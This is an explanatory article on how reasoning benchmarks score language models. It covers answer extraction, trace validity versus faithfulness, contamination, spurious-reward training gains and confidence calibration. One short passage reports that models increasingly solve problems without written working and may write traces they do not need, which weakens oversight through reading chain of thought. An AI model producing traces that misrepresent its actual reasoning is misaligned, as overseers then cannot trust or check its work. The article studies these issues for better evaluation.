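# Outcome-level and mechanism-level evaluation in reasoning benchmarks, and the calibration of both

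## What is scored when a model's reasoning is tested

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, each of which normally takes several steps to work out. Researchers give the questions to a language model and report the share of its answers that match the known ones. GSM8K, among the most widely used, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems. MATH has harder, competition-style problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions on subjects from physics to art history. Developers quote scores on such tests when they release a model, often as evidence of "mathematical" or "graduate-level" reasoning, but *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scores are usually plain answer accuracy.

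Most current models write out some working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they commit to an answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that this began as a prompting trick, when adding "Let's think step by step" to a question was enough to produce a trace. Later, developers trained models to write long traces. A trace can help because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the computation behind each token has a fixed depth. Once the model has written a number, every later token can draw on it, so writing lets the model spread a calculation over as many steps as the problem needs. But a model that can use its trace this way may not have done so on a particular question.

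### How an answer becomes a score

A reasoning test might include this problem: "A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens, and 5 pens break. How many unbroken pens remain?" The answer key lists 31.

A model's response is running text, so the grading program first has to find the answer in it. The simplest method is a text pattern, such as "take the last number in the response". That rule works on "so 31 pens remain" but fails on "31 pens remain out of 36", where it picks up 36 and marks a right answer wrong. The choice of extraction rule can change a score substantially. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, generated one set of GSM8K responses with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B and scored the same responses under three rules. Accuracy was 90.37% under the last-number rule, 87.87% under a rule that accepted only a number after a fixed marker, and 54.59% under a looser rule that searched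 for certain phrases and equals signs.

Patterns are also unreliable when one answer has several correct forms, such as 15.5 and 31/2. Many evaluators therefore use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether two expressions are equivalent. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses both methods for its mathematics questions. A rule confirms the easy matches, and GPT-5.2 checks the rest. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses patterns for some multiple-choice questions, an equality-checking model for some open answers and software tests for some programming tasks (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Outcome-level evaluation scores what a model finally delivers, including any confidence it states, without examining how the model got there. All nine evaluations in the firm's headline index (version 5.0.1) are of this kind, and what they score is an answer, a file or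 a change to a program. Nwadike and colleagues rank reasoning claims by the strength of the evidence behind them, and they put answer-only results on the lowest level.

Rule-based graders make mistakes too, mostly by being too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic answer checkers, cites a rule-based one that produced 10.4% false negatives (right answers marked wrong) and no false positives on 500 MATH problems. The answer key can also be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Answer scores are still useful, but a gap of a few points between two published scores may come more from the grading than from the models.

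### Four ways to reach 31

Suppose now that the grading works perfectly, and that four responses to the pens problem all end in 31.

| Response | What the model writes | Is the answer right? | Are the steps right? | Did the steps produce the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound working | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 5 = 31. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancelling errors | 3 × 12 = 35. 4 pens break. 35 − 4 = 31. | Yes | No | Yes |
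| Recalled answer | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 5 = 31. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bare answer | 31. | Yes | No steps to check | No steps to use |

The recalled answer has exactly the same text as the sound working, but the model that wrote it had seen the problem during training and memorized the answer, and the steps it wrote had no influence on the 31 at the end. Scoring only the final answer gives all four responses full marks.

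Each of these has real counterparts, but their frequency varies a good deal with the model and the task. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three models that were at the frontier when the study began. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a false step. The study counted any false claim, even one with no bearing on the result, so a false step did not necessarily invalidate the argument. Puduppully and colleagues found a higher rate in a much more artificial setting. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems and tested them on longer problems than any in the training data. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid steps.

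Recall is a risk whenever benchmark questions leak into the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Nwadike and colleagues describe a mild form, in which the model has seen thousands of similar problems and can complete a familiar pattern, and a severe form, in which it has seen the test question itself or a near-copy.

Models can now answer hard problems without writing out their steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on that work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A model that can solve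 such problems without written steps can also write a trace that it doesn't need.

### Answer, steps and mechanism

The last three columns of the table correspond to three different measurements. Outcome-level evaluation covers whether the answer is right.

A trace has step validity if its steps are correct and support the conclusion, whether or not the model used them. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when each step is correct under the rules of the subject and the steps agree with one another and with the final answer. Checking validity in the pens example requires only multiplication.

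Mechanism-level evaluation tests what produced the answer, usually by changing a suspected cause and observing the effect. Causal reliance is the degree to which the answer depends on a given step or on the whole trace. Faithfulness is a broader term for how accurately the trace represents the process that produced the answer. For example, if a "31?" scribbled beside the pens problem makes the model more confident in its result, the model might rely on every step it writes but not mention the scribble. Its trace would then show causal reliance without being fully faithful.

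Some authors group validity and faithfulness under one term. Nwadike and colleagues use "process-based evaluation", and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "process-level evaluation" for a similar mixture that also includes whether the model detects and corrects its errors. These terms work well enough as a contrast with answer scoring, but a report that a model did well on "process" is unclear, because reasoning can be valid without being faithful, or faithful without being valid. In the example of the cancelling errors, the model used invalid steps, and in the example of the recalled answer, it ignored valid ones. A combined score could rate the two cases equally, although a developer would need quite different remedies for them.

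Checking validity takes only the problem and the text, whereas checking mechanism normally means running the model again under changed conditions. Puduppully and colleagues use a program that checks steps exactly, but they don't conclude anything about faithfulness from it, since a model that writes an invalid trace may have done useful reasoning internally.

### Why reading the trace is not enough

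The sound working and the recalled answer are identical, character for character, so no program, judge or expert reader can tell them apart from the text alone.

An intervention can help. It deliberately changes the question, a written step or the model's internal state, while keeping everything else as fixed as possible. If we replace 36 with 46 in the pens trace and let the model continue, it should arrive at 41 if it takes its answer from the written step, but still give 31 if it recalled the answer. Nwadike and colleagues propose essentially this test, reasoning that if the model depends on a step, changing that step should change the answer in a predictable way.

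The prediction matters because if the model answers 17 after the edit, the odd-looking text may simply have thrown it off. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, make this objection to tests that only measure how much performance drops. A drop shows that the tokens matter, but not that a particular step carried its particular content into the answer. They therefore design each intervention to have one specific expected answer, such as 41 here. They also add controls, which are comparison interventions whose result is known in advance. One of their controls makes the change after the model has answered, when the change can't affect that answer. In the pens problem, a control might replace "boxes" with "cartons" and leave the numbers alone, and if the answer changes anyway, the test is picking up general disturbance.

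Even a well-controlled edit leaves some doubt. A capable model may silently correct 3 × 12 = 46 and answer 31, even though it would have relied on the written 36 without the edit. Conversely, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane note that a changed answer may come from the model re-reading a transcript that no longer makes sense, which isn't quite what happened in the original run.

Changing the question can show whether a model calculates its answer or repeats a stored one. If 6 pens break instead of 5, a model that calculates will output 30, while one that repeats a stored answer will still output 31. But this test can't show whether the calculation happened in the written reasoning or inside the network, so it would not detect written reasoning that had no effect on the answer.

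### Repeated attempts and training on right answers

Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is correct. Artificial Analysis estimates it by averaging over repeated runs: four correct attempts out of five at the pens problem would give 0.8. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts reaches the correct final answer. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, then

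pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 and pass@k can differ sharply. A model that always solves the same half of a benchmark and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, as does a model that solves every question half the time. With ten attempts per question, the first model stays at 50% and the second reaches 99.9%. Pass@k therefore gives an idea of what a model can solve, provided that something else can pick out the correct attempt. It still scores only final answers, so an attempt in which two errors happen to cancel out counts as a success.

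Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same kind of check for training. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program rewards those with correct final answers, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an influential reasoning model, learned this way. According to Puduppully and colleagues, its rewards depended on the correctness of the answer and the output format, not directly on the content of the trace.

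In the method DeepSeek used, as Cai and colleagues describe it, each attempt's reward counts relative to the average of its group. Suppose a group contains the table's four responses to the pens problem and a fifth whose final answer is 33, with 1 given for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.8, so each of the four gets +0.2 and the fifth gets −0.8. Training therefore reinforces the cancelling errors as strongly as the sound working. Errors that cancel on this problem will seldom cancel on the next, so sound working should receive more reward over thousands of problems. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to improve a model's reasoning.

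### Two senses of calibration

Confidence calibration is the agreement between a model's stated or implied probability of being right and how often it is right. In the usual illustration, given by Cai and colleagues, a model that puts its confidence at 80% should be correct about 80% of the time. Checking this takes many answers, such as a hundred given at 80%, because a single answer to the pens problem can't show whether 80% was appropriate. Confidence calibration is an outcome-level measure because it requires only the answers, the confidences and an answer key. A model could therefore be well calibrated even if its reasoning traces had no effect on its answers.

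Instrument calibration measures how often the test, rather than the model, errs, by running it on cases whose true status is known. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) ran its answer grader on 114 constructed MATH cases, including exact answers, different answers, answers in other notation and empty answers. The grader got 99.1% right, and its one mistake was to accept an empty answer. Such cases are easy to build when the grader only has to decide whether two answers match. They are much harder to build for faithfulness, because someone has to know what produced the model's answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that no gold-standard measure exists where that knowledge is missing, and treats the existing metrics as proxies.

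A claim that a model's reasoning has improved needs calibration evidence for both outcome-level and mechanism-level evaluation. Suppose a new version answers more questions correctly but is 95% confident in the answers it still gets wrong. Its users have no better way of knowing which answers to trust. Suppose also that editing a written step to introduce a mistake changed the final answer in 70% of the old version's responses but changes it in only 60% of the new version's. The new version may rely less on its written reasoning, or it may only be better at spotting and repairing the mistake. In the second case, the test has become less sensitive, and the model's reliance may not have changed. Distinguishing these explanations requires trials on cases where the degree of reliance is already known.

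## How final-answer scores can rise without better reasoning

An accuracy score mixes responses whose written steps are valid with responses whose steps are not. Let v be the share of responses with a valid trace, a the chance that such a response ends in the right answer, and b the chance that a response with an invalid trace does. Then

accuracy = v·a + (1 − v)·b.

Suppose a fraction v of a model's reasoning traces are valid, and the model answers correctly with probability a when the trace is valid and b when it isn't. With v = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the model scores 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%. If the next version scores 72%, v may have risen to 0.7, so more of the traces are valid (0.63 + 0.09). Or v may have stayed at 0.5 while b rose to 0.54, so the model gets more right answers from invalid reasoning (0.45 + 0.27). The reasoning could even have got worse, since v = 0.4 and b = 0.6 also give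 72%. With three unknowns and one measured number, we can't tell from the score alone which of them changed.

The formula also doesn't account for whether the model used its steps, so the recalled answer to the pens problem counts towards v. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) adds that a correct solution may just be the result of a long search or many samples. Changes in the testing procedure can also raise a score, even if the model stays the same.

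### Test questions in the training data

A model that has seen a question and its answer can answer correctly regardless of the reasoning it writes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for this in Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba that many RLVR researchers use. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B (about 7 billion parameters) the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and let it continue. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and 53.6% of its continuations contained the right answer. For Meta's Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

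Mathematical skill doesn't help much in guessing how a question will end. On LiveMathBench, released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, the same model's figures fell to 0% and 2%. On the AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, it completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. This is strong evidence that the older problems were in its training data, but it doesn't show how many of them the model could have solved anyway.

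Measuring the effect of a leak properly requires control over the training data. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch, with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set mixed into the training text. Up to ten copies made little difference to accuracy, but at around 100 copies it jumped to the ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, accuracy fell back to roughly zero, the level of models that had never seen the test, so the entire gain in this experiment came from memorization. However, the largest model had only 344 million parameters and couldn't do competition mathematics to begin with. The experiment can't rule out that a bigger model might learn something transferable from leaked solutions.

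Leaked solutions don't distort scores on every benchmark. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, compared five models' results on 88 problems with solutions online and 126 without, and found no significant difference. Its rubrics cover the whole argument, so a model gets little credit for remembering only the conclusion.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies of benchmark questions from the training data isn't enough to prevent contamination, because paraphrases, forum discussions and fragments of solutions may remain. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no existing detection method works consistently across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

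An alternative is to change the questions and see whether the score drops. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each to make 50 test sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models. For 21 of them, the score on the original questions was above the typical score on the variants, as one would expect if the originals had leaked into the training data. The scores of GPT-4o and Llama3-8B barely dropped on the variants.

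Mirzadeh and colleagues also treat the spread in scores between test sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. The spread is much weaker evidence than the drop, because a model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would show a gap of roughly 18 points between the best and worst of 50 such sets by luck alone.

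### Shortcuts and answer formats

School problems rarely contain a number that the solver doesn't need, so a model can often get the right answer by using every number in a calculation. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for this shortcut by adding irrelevant clauses. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five. Across the models, such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65%. The strongest model tested was o1-preview, so these figures come from models that are now several generations old, but the shortcut still illustrates how b can be high on ordinary questions.

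Multiple-choice tests allow further shortcuts. Nwadike and colleagues cite a question about where Sammy might go if he "wanted to go to where the people were". A model can pick the option "populated areas" by word association alone. Blind guessing among four options gives b = 0.25. If a model learns to eliminate two wrong options without working out the answer, b rises to 0.5, and with v = 0.5 and a = 0.9 its accuracy rises from 57.5% to 70%.

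Answer extraction can produce a similar jump. If a grading program finds only five out of every six correct answers a model gives, a model with a true accuracy of 72% will score 60%. Training the model to write its answers where the program searches would add 12 points without changing any of the answers.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of RLVR's apparent gain comes from a change in answer format. The study ran four pairs of 7B models, each a base model and an existing RLVR-trained version of it, on three multiple-choice tests outside the training domain. Lyu scored the same outputs twice, once with extraction programs from public code and once with a single program that accepts a clearly stated answer whether it is in the text or in a marked box. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with the single program, so about 82% of the reported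 gain came from the change in format. When language models read the responses instead, the estimate was 77%. The base models tended to write "the correct answer is B", while the trained ones more often put the B in the box, where most of the public programs search first.

This result doesn't apply to every RLVR gain. Format explained almost none of the improvement in a 32B pair that used a different training recipe. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base models and the trained models already boxed nearly all their answers, so boxing could add little. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some extraction programs to tests that the programs' developers don't use them for, so the 82% figure shouldn't be used to correct published scores.

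Bugs in evaluation code also affect scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used evaluation package gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of about 70%, and they worked with its developers to raise that to 100%.

### Larger budgets

Every test limits how many tokens a model may write. A model that reaches the limit before stating its answer gets no credit, however good its reasoning was. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) found that lowering the limit reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions. The work it surveyed used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. A higher limit may well lead to more valid traces, but the older model in a comparison might improve just as much under the same limit.

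Systems can also use more computation by making several attempts and submitting the most common answer. On a yes/no question that a model gets right 60% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts is right 68% of the time, even though the model and its reasoning in each attempt are the same. Cai and colleagues note that extra sampling reduces random error but not shared systematic error. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32%.

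### Sampling noise

For a test of n independent questions and a model with accuracy p, the standard error of a single run is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 50% accuracy on 30 questions, the standard error of a score is √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or about 9 points. A model whose true accuracy is 50% could easily score 40% or 60%. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of about 13 points. If a team tests five equally good versions once each and reports the best score, that score will be about 10 points too high on average.

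Small tests are common. On the AIME, for example, each question is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the 2024 AIME and up to 13 on a 40-question competition set. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

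They then retested published models under one procedure, with ten runs for each AIME. The table gives average accuracy for some of these models, listing each starting model above versions that researchers trained from it with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B (start) | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
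| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start) | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (start) | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% |

The Open-RS models gained 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks in their developers' tests, but showed no significant improvement in the retest. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero did improve on both years' AIME, so some gains remain under careful testing.

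LIMR and Oat-Zero improved scores on the 2024 AIME but not on the 2025 AIME, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete some of the 2024 problems from memory but none of the 2025 ones. The pattern is consistent with contamination, but the 2025 problems were also harder for the starting model, which might have hidden a small gain.

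### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, took the correct answers out of RLVR altogether. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500 in their setup, with five different rewards:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
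| Chance (a 50% probability for any response) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned from it which answers were right. The gains were also specific to certain models. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly improved little or got worse under the uninformative rewards. On the 2025 AIME, rewards other than the correct answer changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

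Random rewards push a model in a consistent direction, which Shao and colleagues trace to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6. Inside the band, the pushes from random rewards cancel out on average. Outside it, only pushes back toward the band count, so the token tends to return. Wu and colleagues consider a token that starts at 0.85. The top of its band is 1.02, and a probability can't exceed 1, so the downward correction never applies. The upward correction still applies if the token falls below the band. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

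What was Qwen already likely to write? According to Shao and colleagues, part of the answer is Python code. The model wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it had no way to run it, and predicted the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of responses with code and 28.0% of those without. These figures fit a formula like the one for valid traces:

0.65 × 60.9% + 0.35 × 28.0% = 49.4%.

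Random rewards eventually raised the share of responses using code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed fixed, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by 10 points, to about 59.5%. The switch to code could therefore account for roughly half of the 21.4-point gain, assuming that the questions that switched were no harder than the rest. An intervention also supports the idea that code matters. Forcing every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 64.4% with no training, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

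Wu and colleagues favour a different explanation, that random rewards help the model retrieve memorized answers. They built RandomCalculation, a generator of new arithmetic expressions, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with 5 and 10 steps. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the starting version. Random rewards produced no reliable gain, and inverting the correct rewards made performance collapse. They conclude that contamination explains the MATH-500 results.

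RandomCalculation is free of leaks, but it also differs from MATH-500 in other ways. It tests long arithmetic instead of competition problems, and its answers have many decimal places, so the researchers used a graded reward instead of a right-or-wrong one. Its tokens also start at middling probabilities, where clipping has little effect whether or not anything leaked. The experiment is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but it can't separate the effect of memorized answers from that of other strong habits. *Checking the Checkers* lists a third position, that clipping is too weak to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain, and considers the question open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), for instance, holds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

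The size of the gain is also in doubt, because the starting score was low. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same starting model at 64.3%, about 15 points higher. Wu and colleagues got 53.6% from it while showing it only 60% of each question. In an essay on seven popular reinforcement-learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most had understated their starting models' scores through poor prompts, answer extraction, sampling settings or token limits. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested starting model. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a page by the *Spurious Rewards* team, similarly describes an irrelevant prompt that improved Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without training.

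Correct rewards still beat random ones on the 2025 AIME and on RandomCalculation. Whether they create new abilities or bring out existing ones is a separate dispute. But a gain on MATH-500 with a Qwen2.5 model is poor evidence of better reasoning, since a random reward can produce most of it. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues advise testing methods on several model families.

### What better tests can rule out

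Testing on new problems is the most direct remedy for leaks. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tests a training method on Qwen2.5-7B with competition problems from 2025 and 2026, all released after the model, so it can't have memorized them. This safeguard no longer works once newer models train on data that includes those problems, and it doesn't cover familiar types of problem. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes cases where "the item is new, but the template is not", so a model can follow a well-practised pattern that a search for overlapping text won't detect.

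Generated variants can supply new questions indefinitely, and they prevent a model from reciting a stored answer. A model can still solve them by following a template, though, because changing the numbers in a problem about pens leaves the same kind of problem. Kim and Kim suggest pairing two kinds of change. One alters surface details but keeps the relation that determines the solution, so a model that has grasped the relation should solve the new version in the same way. The other alters the relation, so the solution should change too. A model that follows a template might pass the first test and fail the second.

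Averaging repeated runs reduces only part of the noise in a score. The rest comes from which questions were chosen, and only more questions can reduce it. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 questions, averaging ten runs cuts the standard error from 9 points to about 3. If it instead solves the same half every time, it scores exactly 50% in every run, but a different draw of 30 questions could still move its score by 9 points or more.

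To rule out changes in procedure as the cause of a higher score, researchers have to give the old and new models the same token limit and number of attempts, choose prompts that suit each model, and score both with the same extraction rule. Some of this takes little work, since Lyu's method needs only the stored outputs and a second extraction program.

Suppose a model passes all of these tests, and its rise from 60% to 72% holds up on fresh problems, over many runs and at a matched budget. Its developers can then say that it solves more new problems of this kind, but not whether v rose to 0.7 or b rose to 0.54, because a general-purpose shortcut also works on fresh problems. For instance, all the correct answers with invalid steps that Puduppully and colleagues counted were to newly generated problems. Measuring v, a and b separately requires grading the written steps.

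## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

Researchers can learn more from the same test by recording the model's confidence in each answer. Two models might both score 70%, but one might report low confidence in most of its wrong answers while the other reports the same confidence in every answer. Users of the first model can use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

### Getting a confidence from a model

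The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it for a number between 0 and 100 along with its answer. This works even when outsiders can see only the model's text, but the numbers are coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 commercial and open models. On one of its tests, 91% of the confidence numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models.

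Token probabilities give a finer measure of confidence. Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the model's confidence in the whole answer. If the model writes 31 as two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, its confidence is 0.72. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) also tests a variant in which researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".

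Evaluators can estimate a model's confidence from how often its sampled answers agree, without access to its probabilities. If eight of ten attempts at the pens problem end in 31, the confidence in 31 is 0.8. This takes ten times as much computation as a single attempt, and a mistake that the model makes consistently will get a high confidence.

The right confidence also depends on when the model gives it. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ask the model for its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, its confidence beforehand should ideally be 0.6. Afterwards, it should ideally be near 1 for the successful attempts and near 0 for the others, because the model can now take the particular solution into account.

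### Scoring the confidences

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

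ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between each confidence and the result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

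Suppose a model gives ten answers at a confidence of 0.9, and seven are right. The table shows its scores, followed by three variations.

| Confidences | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every answer | 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 for six right answers, 0.25 for the other four | 70% | 0 | 0.075 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 for every answer | 85% | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

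Replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 removes the whole calibration error without changing a single answer or step. The Brier score improves only slightly, for a reason that is easy to see when every answer has the same confidence c and the accuracy is p:

Brier = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

Relabelling reduces the first term from 0.04 to 0. The second term stays at 0.21 until the model gets more answers right or starts giving different confidences to different answers, as in the third row.

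In the last row, the model still gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, but ECE falls to 0.05 because more of its answers are right. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn about this effect in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* and add a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. That measure shows the direction of the error, but it would also fall from 0.20 to 0.05 here. Reporting average confidence and AUROC alongside ECE is safer.

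Both effects occur in practice. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's stated confidences had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. They then trained a second model to predict whether each of the first model's answers was right. Using those predictions as the confidences cut ECE to 0.07 and raised AUROC to 0.66, without changing the answers or traces. Finlay and colleagues' comparison includes a 30-billion-parameter model with an excellent ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, which suggests that it gave nearly the same confidence to every answer, like the model in the second row.

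### Does reasoning improve calibration?

Studies disagree on this, partly because they use different tasks and confidence measures, and partly because changes in accuracy affect ECE. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains on reasoning tasks. It compares the stated confidences of models from the same family after different kinds of training. The table shows its results for 32B models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The fourth column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin and is an upper limit on it otherwise.

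| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, general training | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.85 | 0.695 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fine-tuned on reasoning traces | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.90 | 0.813 |
| Skywork-32B, further reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.70 | 0.928 |

Fine-tuning on traces cut ECE by two thirds, but average confidence probably rose slightly, from about 0.85 to 0.90, so the fall in ECE came from a 56-point gain in accuracy. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the confidence scores became more informative. Skywork's result is more striking because its ECE improved despite its lower accuracy. If the other model was overconfident throughout, Skywork's average confidence must have been much lower too.

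Zeng and colleagues also found that AUPRC-N, which measures how well low confidence picks out wrong answers, fell from 0.959 to 0.753 after the fine-tuning. They suggest that the remaining errors were harder to separate by confidence. That may be true of some errors, but the drop is weak evidence for it because uninformative confidences would score about the share of wrong answers, which fell from 0.90 to 0.34. The fine-tuned model was therefore further above chance than before, in line with its higher AUROC.

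RLVR looks worse in studies where the researchers trained the model themselves. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But the final ECE and Brier score both equalled the error rate, 0.37, which is consistent with a model that claims nearly 100% confidence in every answer. On six other datasets, where RLVR hardly changed accuracy, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In Finlay and colleagues' RLVR-trained models, ECE also matched the error rate. Their 7B model had an accuracy of 0.789 and an ECE of 0.211 on mathematics.

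Ma and colleagues found that during training, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on the 2024 AIME rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *FABSVer* (2026) similarly cites several studies in which RLVR-trained models often judged their own wrong solutions to be correct. A plausible reason is that a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-founded answer, but this doesn't explain why Skywork's calibration improved. Skywork's developers started from a model that already wrote long traces, whereas Damani and colleagues started from a base model, but neither study isolates the effect of that difference.

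### Task and difficulty

Reasoning helps less when a question depends on a fact that the model doesn't know. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning the 32B model on traces raised ECE from 0.623 to 0.702, while accuracy rose only from 5.3% to 7.3%. Across SimpleQA and a second factual test, the fine-tuned model declined to answer 76 questions, down from 2,492 before fine-tuning.

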